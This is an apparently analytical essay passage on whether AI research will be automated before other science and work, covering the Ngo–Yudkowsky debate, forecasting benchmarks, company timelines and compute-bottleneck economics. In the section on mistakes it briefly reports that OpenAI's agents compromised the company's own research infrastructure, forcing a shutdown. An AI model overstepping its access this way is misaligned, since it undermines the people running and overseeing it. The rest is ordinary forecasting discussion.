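A more ambitious argument is that the abilities cannot be supplied one at a time. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, debated this at length in an online chat in September 2021. Both were concerned with safety and wanted to know whether people could get valuable science out of an AI system before any system could take over the world. The answer also matters to forecasters, because if skill at science comes with skill at almost everything else, no system will make major discoveries while remaining mediocre overall.

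Yudkowsky argued that nobody can build a system that drives red cars superbly but can't drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He suggested that science and practical action also share more than people suppose, and that mathematicians reuse abilities their ancestors needed for chipping hand-axes and dealing with one another. He called the shared part "deep problem-solving patterns" and contrasted it with GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, which he thought had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns. He admitted that he had never had much luck explaining what the deep patterns were, but said that people who didn't know them would think abilities were more separate than they are. Ngo replied that people who don't know how two abilities work also tend to lump them together, and Yudkowsky agreed.

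Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. He thought a fairly shallow system might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, by memorising a huge stock of proof patterns and searching very deeply. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out. In a later comment on his written follow-up with Ngo, he said the same of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about how prime numbers are distributed. He did not accept that such a system could design working machines out of molecules, and called the two tasks "legitimately different orders of problem".

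During the chat they had identified three differences between proving theorems and doing science:

- A computer can check a formal proof, whereas people have to understand and judge a scientific result.
- A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, so the system must have some model of that world.
- A scientist usually has to devise experiments, which means planning actions for the sake of what they will reveal.

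Molecular machines add a further difficulty, because they have to work amid all the complications of the physical world. Yudkowsky placed the analysis of particle collider data in between. A system that only analysed data from a collider that others had built and run would need less ability than one that designed its own experiments.

Ngo thought that each of these differences was a matter of degree. An agent might plan experiments very well over a few hours or days but lose track of its work after a month, because nobody had trained it to work for that long. Such an agent could be an excellent scientist on short projects but a very poor chief executive. Ngo also noted that computers had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with far less general ability than people had expected them to need. He thought the pattern would continue through theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of scientific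 research.

Ngo later put his view in terms of comparative advantage, meaning what a system is relatively good at compared with people. In his analogy, humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI system could have the opposite bias. Ngo does not expect a system that does a lot of groundbreaking science to be narrow by today's standards. He hopes that it will be much better at science than at seizing power, at least at first, but accepts that a sufficiently capable system would be good at both. One weakness of the analogy is that the order of events might reflect interest more than ability, since few people have ever worked on the Riemann hypothesis and nearly everyone has worked at getting on with other people.

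Part of the disagreement is about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Ngo argued that the two species' brains are too similar, and the species diverged too recently, for a new way of thinking to have evolved since. In his view, chimpanzees have considerable general intelligence, but evolution never shaped it for technology because they had no culture in which inventions could accumulate. If he is right, a mind's abilities depend heavily on what it was trained for, and a system trained on science could stay weak elsewhere. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, objected that predicting the world and influencing it seem much more alike than chimpanzee social life and science do.

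Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics from the start, so new theorems from AI systems are weak evidence against his view. The evidence would be strong if a system made a major discovery in biology by planning its own experiments but still could not manage a small business.

### The chain argument

Another argument that discovery needs all-round ability does not rely on a theory of how minds work. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, consider projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Such projects need many different skills and run into unforeseen obstacles. Much of the work has to happen in sequence, because later steps depend on earlier findings. One serious weakness anywhere can therefore stop the whole project.

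For a project with eight independent stages, the chances multiply, as in the thirteen-step example.

| Chance of success at each of eight stages | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| 95% at every stage | 66% |
| 70% at every stage | 6% |
| 95% at seven stages, 1% at one | 0.7% |
| 70% at seven stages, with a person at 95% doing the other | 8% |

In the third row, the system matches a very good researcher at seven stages but fails more than 99% of the time because of the eighth. Even if it performed the other seven perfectly, it would succeed only 1% of the time.

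If a system is bad at only the eighth stage, a person can do that stage instead. If she succeeds 95% of the time, the project's chance of success returns to 66%. Bisht and colleagues recommend this arrangement, which they call a co-scientist, and cite a controlled study in which people and AI working together produced the best scientific work and quality fell under full automation. But a person can do little for a system that is mediocre at every stage. In the last row of the table, she would have to contribute to about thirteen projects for each success.

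She has less work to do if the system's weak stage is the first one, choosing a good question. Once she has chosen it, the system can attempt the other seven stages repeatedly. If it has a 70% chance of succeeding at each stage, each attempt has an 8% chance of success, and thirty independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. If the weak stage is the last one, judging whether the result is correct, she has to examine all thirty attempts.

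The arithmetic also assumes that a mistake at one stage ruins everything after it. When mistakes show up immediately, the system can repeat the stage. With three tries at each stage, the chance of success per stage rises from 70% to 97%, and the chance for the whole project rises from 6% to 80%. Programmers and mathematicians using a proof assistant often find out about a mistake immediately. A biologist may not find out for months, so the chain argument is much stronger in biology.

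Barnett and Gillen argue that a human helper would be too slow. A system that made research thirty times faster would have to do about 97% of the work, and they think a system that could do that much could very likely do nearly all of it. This is a reasonable point about an enormous acceleration of science, but it is weaker against the claim that a system below expert level could make some major discoveries, since one person working at an ordinary pace might be enough for those.

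### Testing research judgment

Most writers leave research judgment to the human researcher. It is hard to measure because it can take decades to find out whether a question was worth asking. Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery absent from its training data, to see whether it starts to generate the right questions.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill, forecasting, using 4,760 scientific advances made public between January 2024 and March 2026. About half were in biology or AI. The natural science advances came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI advances came from lists of popular papers and records of benchmark scores.

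One advance, published in December 2025, was the finding that certain compounds strengthened the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the side effects on breathing. The models had to predict whether such a result would appear by a given date and in which month it would be published. They also had to pick the successful approach from four options and propose one of their own, which a language model scored out of ten. The results below cover only advances that came after each model's training data ended, so the six models did not all face the same questions.

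| Model | Will it happen? | Which approach? | Own proposal (out of 10) | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.0 | 6.5 months too late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.0 | 13 months too late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.2 | 10 months too late |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.3 | 26 months too late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.9 | 12 months too late |
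| LLaMA 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.5 | 4 months too late |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | | |

The better models were good at picking out a promising approach from four options, but none could predict which advances would happen. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57% on these questions, and the models were also overconfident on them. All six tended to predict that advances would come later than they did. GPT-5.4, for example, predicted November 2029 for the opioid finding. When Wu and colleagues let the models search for material published before their cutoff dates, forecasts improved only a little, and large errors remained.

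The scores near 50% are hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about, so a failure to foresee the future cannot fully explain the results. The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. Many of the questions whose correct answer was "no" were altered versions of a real finding. One asked whether a method would show the same preference in an opioid compound without strengthening pain relief. Wu and colleagues counted "no" as correct because the actual paper had found the opposite, but another laboratory could still have found what the question described.

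People did better than GPT-4o on similar questions in a smaller study of 100 advances in AI. Given the same background material as the model, they correctly judged whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and picked the right approach 67% of the time, against 40%. But GPT-4o was one of the weaker models in the test, and nobody has run the comparison with GPT-5.4. The participants also answered after the events had taken place. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but some may have half remembered a result.

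Forecasting what other scientists will publish is different from deciding what to study. The models' proposals scored higher for feasibility than for resemblance to the method that had succeeded. GPT-5.4, the best of the six, scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance. However, a researcher who proposed a different method that also worked would lose marks too. Wu and colleagues supplied every question, so the test did not measure whether a model would have thought to ask it.

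Results from a more practical test are less discouraging. Researchers usually guess how an experiment will turn out before deciding whether to run it. On *SciPredict*, a benchmark of such guesses, leading models were about as accurate as human experts but much worse at identifying which of their predictions were reliable. A laboratory that relied on them to choose its experiments could not tell which advice was sound.

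PreScience, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Chicago (Ai2, 2026), comes closer to testing the choice of topics. It covers the decisions behind a paper, including who works together, which earlier work they build on and what they contribute. The researchers linked these steps to simulate twelve months of AI research. According to the University of Chicago, the simulated papers were less varied and less novel than the ones people wrote in the same period, even when the models started from varied material. If real AI systems chose topics this way, adding more of them would mostly produce more work on subjects people already study.

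## The case that AI research will be automated first

AI researchers need judgment as much as other scientists do, so models that choose dull topics in biology will probably choose dull topics in AI too. Forecasters who nevertheless expect AI research to be automated first argue that it is easier to automate than other work and that AI companies will try harder to automate it. They often merge these two claims.

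AI research might be automated first because it is easier to automate than other fields, or because AI companies try harder to automate their own work. If it is easier, it would come first even if companies spread their efforts evenly. If it comes first only because companies try harder, a government that put similar money and talent into another field might get that field automated just as soon.

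### Whether AI research is easier

Nearly all AI research happens on computers, whereas biologists also have to keep cells alive. This is a good reason to expect AI research to be automated before biology, but it doesn't suggest that AI research will be automated before accounting or translation, which people also do on computers.

Working on a computer doesn't make a job simple, either. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (research and development), the research organisation Epoch AI argues that most of a researcher's tasks are not reasoning tasks. They depend on pursuing a goal over many steps, handling images as well as text, and keeping track of a lot of context.

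AI researchers can also test many ideas quickly. An experiment on a small model may take an afternoon, while an experiment on mice may take months. But an improvement found in a small model may not carry over to a large one, and large tests are slow. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, acknowledge that training each new generation of AI could take months and that computing power limits how many experiments a company can run at once. They reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient and could keep shortening them.

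Another advantage is that many of the results can be measured with a number. Eth and Davidson cite work on image recognition, in which the best algorithms of 2017 could get the same results as those of 2012 with one eighteenth of the computing power to run. A generate-and-check search can directly optimize a number like that, as AlphaEvolve did when it cut Gemini's training time. Other improvements are much harder to score. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which was better at conversation than GPT-3.5 and had a convenient interface.

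The parts of AI research that are hardest to score are also the ones that depend most on judgment. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a July 2025 workshop with researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They divide AI research into four ascending levels: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of research. They knew of benchmarks for engineering and experiments but none for ideas or direction. Full automation would require all four, so AI could progress rapidly on the measurable tasks and still fall well short of it.

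Mistakes in AI research usually do little harm. A failed experiment wastes some computing power, while a surgeon's mistake can kill someone, so a system too unreliable for surgery can still be useful in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an exception. The company temporarily shut down a service used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also spent two weeks without any reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Mistakes do little harm as long as their effects stay inside the experiment, but this becomes harder to guarantee as agents gain more ability and access.

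AI research also faces little regulation. Nobody needs a licence to write a training algorithm, whereas a new drug has to go through clinical trials. Toner and colleagues note that the first laws requiring AI companies to disclose information about advanced systems do not focus on the automation of research. A company can also use an automated researcher internally without finding customers for it.

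A company's own safety rules can slow the work, though perhaps not by much. In August 2026, early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led the company to confine it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. An increase for other models offset about 85% of that drop, apparently because researchers who could not use Astra put the chips to other uses.

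These arguments make a fairly strong case that AI research is easier to automate than laboratory science. They are weaker when AI research is compared with other digital jobs, and they seem to suggest that mathematics is easier to automate than AI research. Mathematicians need no training runs, a proof assistant can check a formal proof exactly, a wrong proof harms nobody, and no regulator is involved. A forecaster who considered only ease of automation should probably expect mathematics to be automated first. AI research differs from mathematics mainly in how much money companies have at stake.

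### Why AI companies would try harder

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, much longer than people in the industry typically expect. Erdil thinks forecasters underrate how messy a researcher's job is, and that AI research should not be much easier to automate than remote work in general. In an online discussion of the article, one forecaster mostly agreed about the difficulty but still expected AI research to be automated first, because companies would attempt it before other remote work and had more data and expertise for it than for any other field.

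High salaries are one incentive to automate AI research first. Suppose that running a system that can do one person's whole job costs $200,000 a year. Replacing an AI researcher paid $1 million would save a company $800,000, but replacing a bookkeeper paid $70,000 would lose it $130,000. If the first capable systems are expensive and scarce, companies will use them where human labour costs most.

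OpenAI's spending on AI for its own researchers fits this pattern. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a tenth of its researchers were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. The true cost to OpenAI may be lower, but few firms would spend nearly as much on AI to help a bookkeeper. The salary argument gets weaker as AI prices fall.

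AI companies also know more about AI research than about any other job. Toner and colleagues point out that the companies' researchers understand what the models do well and can choose tasks to suit them. The people who build the models also do AI research, so they naturally test and adapt new models on their own work. One company employee at the workshop had used internal tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made without them.

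AI companies also have private records of their own failed experiments, including the code, logs and results. Agents that learn from published papers miss the failed recipes that laboratories never write up. A system trained on the companies' records might become very good at AI research without becoming much better at chemistry. Toner and colleagues consider it conceivable that companies could fully automate AI research and still lack the data to make their systems useful in other fields.

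Competition adds to the pressure to automate AI research. Researchers often use their company's new model before its release, so an advance in automated research could help the company improve its next model before competitors can buy access to the current one. Toner and colleagues expect companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike some of the consequences. Governments may encourage the companies, since faster progress in AI, chips and military technology would add more to national power than cheaper office work would.

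The most distinctive incentive to automate AI research is that better AI could speed up all later AI research. A better AI system can help build its successor, whereas a new antibiotic does not help chemists find the next one. Eth and Davidson ask whether this feedback would outweigh the tendency for good ideas to become harder to find.

Whether progress accelerates depends on how much more research each improvement requires than the last. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an automated laboratory takes 12 months to double the quality of its software, and that this doubles the amount of research its systems can do each month. If each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next two will take nine months and less than seven months, so progress accelerates. If each requires three times as much, the next two will take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down.

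Eth and Davidson compared the recent rate of software improvement with the growth in the number of human researchers who produced it, and concluded that acceleration was more likely. Their estimate is uncertain, partly because software progress is hard to measure. But companies do not need to be sure of an acceleration to invest heavily in pursuing it, particularly if they think a competitor might achieve it first.

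### What the companies have said

OpenAI has been unusually explicit about making the automation of AI research a priority. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" able to handle entire research projects by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave March 2028 as the date for the more advanced system and called automated AI research a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. By March 2026, the company had made the project its "North Star" and was uniting its work on reasoning models and agents around it (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*).

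On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern target by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It kept the March 2028 target for an automated researcher, which it says would work under human supervision. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If they still do so in 2028, the company could meet its target with a system short of expert level, because choosing what to study is part of an expert's work.

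OpenAI also gives public benefit as a reason for the project. It expects automated research to lower the cost of AI and to help with alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. But it acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic forecast that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, though he did not expect this in 2026. He thought the first demonstration would probably involve a model some way behind the best, because the leading models cost far more and depend on very hard work by many people.

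Statements like these are good evidence that AI research is a priority, especially when a company publishes dates and reorganises its work around them, but weak evidence that AI research is easy to automate. AI companies benefit when investors believe that large advances are close, and OpenAI both defined its intern and decided whether the system met the definition. However, private conversations at the workshop convinced Toner and colleagues that AI companies do use AI heavily in their research, so the interest is evidently more than publicity.

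### How forecasting models build in the order

Some of the best-known forecasts begin with the automation of AI research and then move to other fields. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when AI will reach the following milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can do all of a leading AI project's coding, replacing its entire coding staff |
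| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can do all of the project's AI research, with research judgment as good as the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Is better than the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Is better than the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

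The forecasters estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive by extending a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, then adjusting it for changes in investment and for the help AI gives AI researchers. They next estimate how quickly research judgment will improve. Automated coding lets a project run experiments faster, while better judgment lets it learn more from each one. As computing power becomes the limit on experiments, judgment matters more and further improvements in coding matter less.

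The order of the milestones follows partly from their definitions. A system that can do all AI research can also do the coding, and one that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will almost certainly match them at AI research. The substantive forecast is how long the gaps between milestones will be. The AI Futures Project calls its method for estimating the gap between AI research and other cognitive tasks "very rough". Its model was designed mainly to predict progress in AI software, so it provides little independent evidence that an AI that excels at AI research would still be poor at other jobs.

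It also doesn't imply that everything will happen quickly. When the group revised its model in December 2025, its median date for fully automated coding moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, mostly because it expected less acceleration from partial automation. The new model gave a 43% chance of going from the Automated Coder to Artificial Superintelligence in under three years. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised this to 60% after considering factors outside the model, such as automated chip production.

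An older model, from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), has a separate assumption about how difficult AI research is to automate. Davidson asks how long it will take to go from AI that can readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. He measures the distance in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them.

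The gap is four orders of magnitude, so crossing it would take eight years if effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude each year. A more detailed simulation, in which AI helps improve both software and chips, gives about five years. Davidson then ran the simulation many times with different inputs to reflect his uncertainty, and the median was about four years.

Davidson also assumes that cognitive tasks in software and chip research are "somewhat easier" to automate than those in the wider economy, which lowers his median from about four years to about three. If AI research is much easier to automate, AI will already be doing most of it by the time it can do 20% of other cognitive work, so progress will already be fast when the measured period begins. A reader who rejects this assumption can still accept most of his conclusion.

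The same assumption implies that AI research takes longer than the general economy to go from 20% to 100% automation, with a median of 4.3 years compared with 2.9. This is because AI research reaches 20% earlier, before automation has done much to speed up progress.

### Money for other sciences and ordinary work

Efforts to apply AI to other sciences compete with AI research for money and talent. Google DeepMind has for years run a large science programme, which produced AlphaFold. In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for science using federal data and the national laboratories' supercomputers. Private investors are also funding robotic laboratories. Periodic Labs, a start-up whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, raised $300 million in 2025 to have robots test materials that AI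 proposes.

Such projects could reduce the advantage AI companies get from their private data, because a robotic laboratory can record every failed experiment. But most of them depend on general models from the AI companies, so advances in AI research would help these projects too.

Epoch AI expects most AI systems to earn their revenue from ordinary work unrelated to research and development (R&D). It estimates that R&D accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, with much of the rest coming from investment in equipment and the spread of existing knowledge. It also argues that once AI can do a researcher's entire job, it will be able to do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total.

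The argument about revenue is compatible with AI research being automated first. A company could earn nearly all its money by selling AI for office work and spend it on automating its own research, much as a drug company funds research by selling pills. In programming, earning revenue and automating research hardly conflict, because customers will pay for the same coding agents that AI researchers use. The two aims conflict more over computing power, since a chip running an internal experiment is not serving a customer. A company with patient investors can keep more of its chips for research than one that needs the revenue.

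## The case that AI research is no easier to automate than other work

In a 2025 Epoch AI article, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen) reject the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". They expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research, and they expect most AI revenue to come from ordinary work.

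Erdil and Barnett argue that research looks easier to automate than it is because people picture a scientist forming hypotheses, analysing data and writing code, which language models do well. A researcher also operates complicated software, coordinates with colleagues, handles equipment and keeps a long project on course, and an AI system would need all of these abilities to do the entire job. Most other jobs need them too, often at a lower level, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI to be able to do the work of IT staff or estate agents before it can do all the work of a scientist.

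This is an argument about what AI will be able to do, whereas the actual order also depends on what companies choose to automate.

### Counting a medical scientist's tasks

Erdil and Barnett support their argument with a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, taken from O*NET, a US survey of occupations that scores each task's importance. They marked a task as suitable for "abstract reasoning" if it needed only language, logic or mathematics, including writing reports and code. Six tasks qualified, but only one of them, standardising drug dosages and manufacturing procedures, was among the five most important. The other four in the top five were handling toxic materials safely, evaluating the effects of drugs and other agents, planning and directing studies of disease, and preparing tissue samples.

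Erdil and Barnett describe these labels as guesses, and several could go the other way. Much of planning a study is reasoning, for example, and if that task had passed, the totals would be seven of 14 and two of the top five. Teaching laboratory procedures passed, but it could have failed because a teacher often has to demonstrate them. Weighting the tasks by importance makes little difference, because the six that passed have 40% of the total importance score. The tasks can't be weighted by time, however, because the list does not give the hours each one takes.

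Ratings of this kind have not predicted automation well in the past. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reviews earlier methods that rated the features of tasks or matched tasks to patents. Across the economy, these methods explained perhaps 1–10% of the changes in hiring and wages during previous waves of automation.

The choice of occupation is a bigger problem. Medical scientists handle toxic chemicals and tissue, unlike AI researchers. Erdil and Barnett also asked GPT-4.5, a language model, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only reasoning, those that need complex computer use and those that need physical presence. They concluded that much research depends on physical work and on the ability to pursue goals independently, but that AI research depends mainly on the second. They did not sort the tasks of the jobs they expect AI to automate earlier. Shop workers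 also have to be physically present, so the results are not evidence that AI will replace them before it replaces AI researchers.

For AI research, the argument supports only the conclusion that the job is about as hard to automate as other demanding work on a computer. AI researchers tend to rate it as harder than that, and in the surveys Owen reviews, they put it among the most difficult occupations to automate fully. However, their forecasts of when this would happen ranged from years to centuries away and changed with the wording of the question. People may also overrate the difficulty of the job they know best.

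Nathan Lambert's *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects, gives a different reason to expect broad automation. He observes that AI is getting better at many tasks at once rather than becoming superhuman at a few. He expects that within a few years, AI will be about 95% reliable at many tasks it now completes only 1–5% of the time. If he is right, AI should become a dependable research assistant and a dependable bookkeeper at about the same time.

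### The limit from computing power

Erdil and Barnett also argue that even if AI did take over AI research, progress might speed up by much less than the increase in the number of researchers. Experiments need computing power, and a company that suddenly had a million automated researchers would not have any more chips.

This makes automating a researcher's job less valuable, though no harder, and so weakens the main incentive for AI companies to do it first. The problem is not limited to AI research. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy, in which machine intelligence can grow at the speed of computer science while physical capital and human labour cannot grow that fast.

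How much the shortage of chips would matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of chips with more or better researchers. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps progress, however many researchers there are.

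Economists often use the following formula:

Y = [½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ]^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power, L is research effort and σ is the elasticity. The two factors of ½ give the inputs equal weight, and Y, K and L all start at 1. Erdil and Barnett use an elasticity of 0.7, which makes p about −0.43. If research effort rises to 10 while computing power stays at 1, Lᵖ is about 0.37, the average of that and 1 is about 0.69, and the pace of progress is about 2.4. With 100 times the effort, progress is about 3.7 times as fast. With unlimited effort, Lᵖ falls to zero and progress reaches its ceiling of about five times the starting pace.

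Oberfield and Raval estimated the value of 0.7 in 2014 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett used it because they knew of no good estimate for AI research. They admit that their evidence is poor and that the true value could be 1 or more.

They offer two other reasons to think computing power matters. Of the software fields they examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, at about three to four times a year each. This suggests that the experiments helped, but not that they were irreplaceable. They also point out that software libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without research dramatically speeding up. That is weak evidence, because the tools may have prevented a slowdown as the remaining problems got harder.

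### Replies to the manufacturing estimate

Tom Davidson answers Erdil and Barnett in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He objects that economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research effort many thousands of times. He adds that these estimates describe the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one, which alone would exceed the ceiling of five.

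Davidson also thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible in itself. Unlike a washing-machine factory, AI researchers can test ideas on small versions of their product. They can also stop unpromising experiments early and make every part of the process more efficient. He considers an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 most likely, a judgement based on reasoning and conversations with researchers rather than measurement. He gives only a 10–40% chance that software progress alone will ever produce an acceleration of the size he has in mind, so he and Epoch AI may disagree less than their arguments suggest.

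Researchers also disagree about which input is scarce. As Eth and Davidson argued, more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. On this view, more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of such experiments, because they also let the company train a more capable leading model, and the experiments have to keep up with it. Davidson answers that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years, even though training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips and the world has therefore been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of this size.

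A commenter on Davidson's article on the forum LessWrong doubted that history is evidence against the sceptic's view. The commenter argued that a company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still devote half of its training budget to 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the main run. Davidson thought that companies had increased their largest runs faster than their total computing power, but he wasn't sure.

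Another commenter objected to the formula itself by imagining a company with today's chips and a single researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of the usual speed. The formula would imply that even billions of brilliant researchers could make progress only a few times faster than Bob, yet real companies are already much faster than he would be. Davidson replied that equal weights suit a company short of both researchers and chips, while Bob's would be short only of researchers. He added that today's companies seem to be short of both, since they pay very high salaries and their researchers still ask for more computing power.

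He found a related point more persuasive. The computing power available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while human effort had grown by a factor of perhaps a thousand to ten thousand. If the elasticity were as low as 0.7, the shortage of people should be severe by now. This objection is weaker if the scarce input is large experiments, because their number has changed much less.

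### Estimates for AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of computing power and staff changed as the relative prices of the two changed.

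Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If computing power is the relevant input, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so researchers can easily replace chips. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages, and the companies kept paying for such experiments. If these experiments are the relevant input, the estimate is −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

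The table shows what these estimates would imply if computing power and the size of the largest models stayed fixed, using the same formula with equal weights.

| Elasticity | Source | Progress with 10 times the effort | With 100 times | With unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | Low end of Davidson's range | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
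| 1 | High end of Davidson's range | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, computing power | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |

The data are not good enough to choose between the top and bottom rows. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. If the true ratio was constant, the estimates hold even if it wasn't a third, but if it changed, both estimates could be distorted, especially the one for large experiments. Their staff figures also include people who do no research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu both later worked on, describes their findings as inconclusive.

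The equal weights are uncertain too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading companies. Giving computing power a weight of two thirds lowers the ceiling in the manufacturing case from 5 to about 2.6. With an elasticity of 1, ten times the effort would speed up progress by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3.2. A researcher on Google's Gemini models, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, guessed that the project would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. This is only one person's rough guess, but it would fit an elasticity of 1 and a weight of 0.7 on computing power.

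Better evidence would have to come from experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, perhaps using AI agents in place of people to save money. They also suggest the even cheaper option of asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Only a company with a lot of computing power could run the most informative versions of these tests.

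### What eight AI researchers expected in 2024

Before AI agents were in wide use, Owen held hour-long interviews for Epoch AI with eight AI researchers about which parts of their work AI could take over. Three worked or had recently worked at large AI companies, two on open-source projects, and one at a start-up. The other two were graduate students. Eight people are too few to represent the field, but the interviews show why researchers disagreed.

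The eight participants similarly described choosing a direction as quick but largely decisive for whether a project was worthwhile, and writing and debugging code as much slower. All eight expected automation over the next five years to mainly affect coding. Two thought agents would carry out whole experiments from a description in ordinary language, which could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. Two were pessimistic, and one participant called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit.

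Two years later, that limit looks too low, though it is hard to say by how much. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures from 2026. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. None of these figures measures research progress, and people may misjudge their own productivity. The lower end of METR's range is still within the participant's limit.

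The two most optimistic participants' predictions have been more accurate so far. OpenAI's automated research intern, announced in September 2026, does roughly what they predicted would exist by 2029, at least by the company's own measurements.

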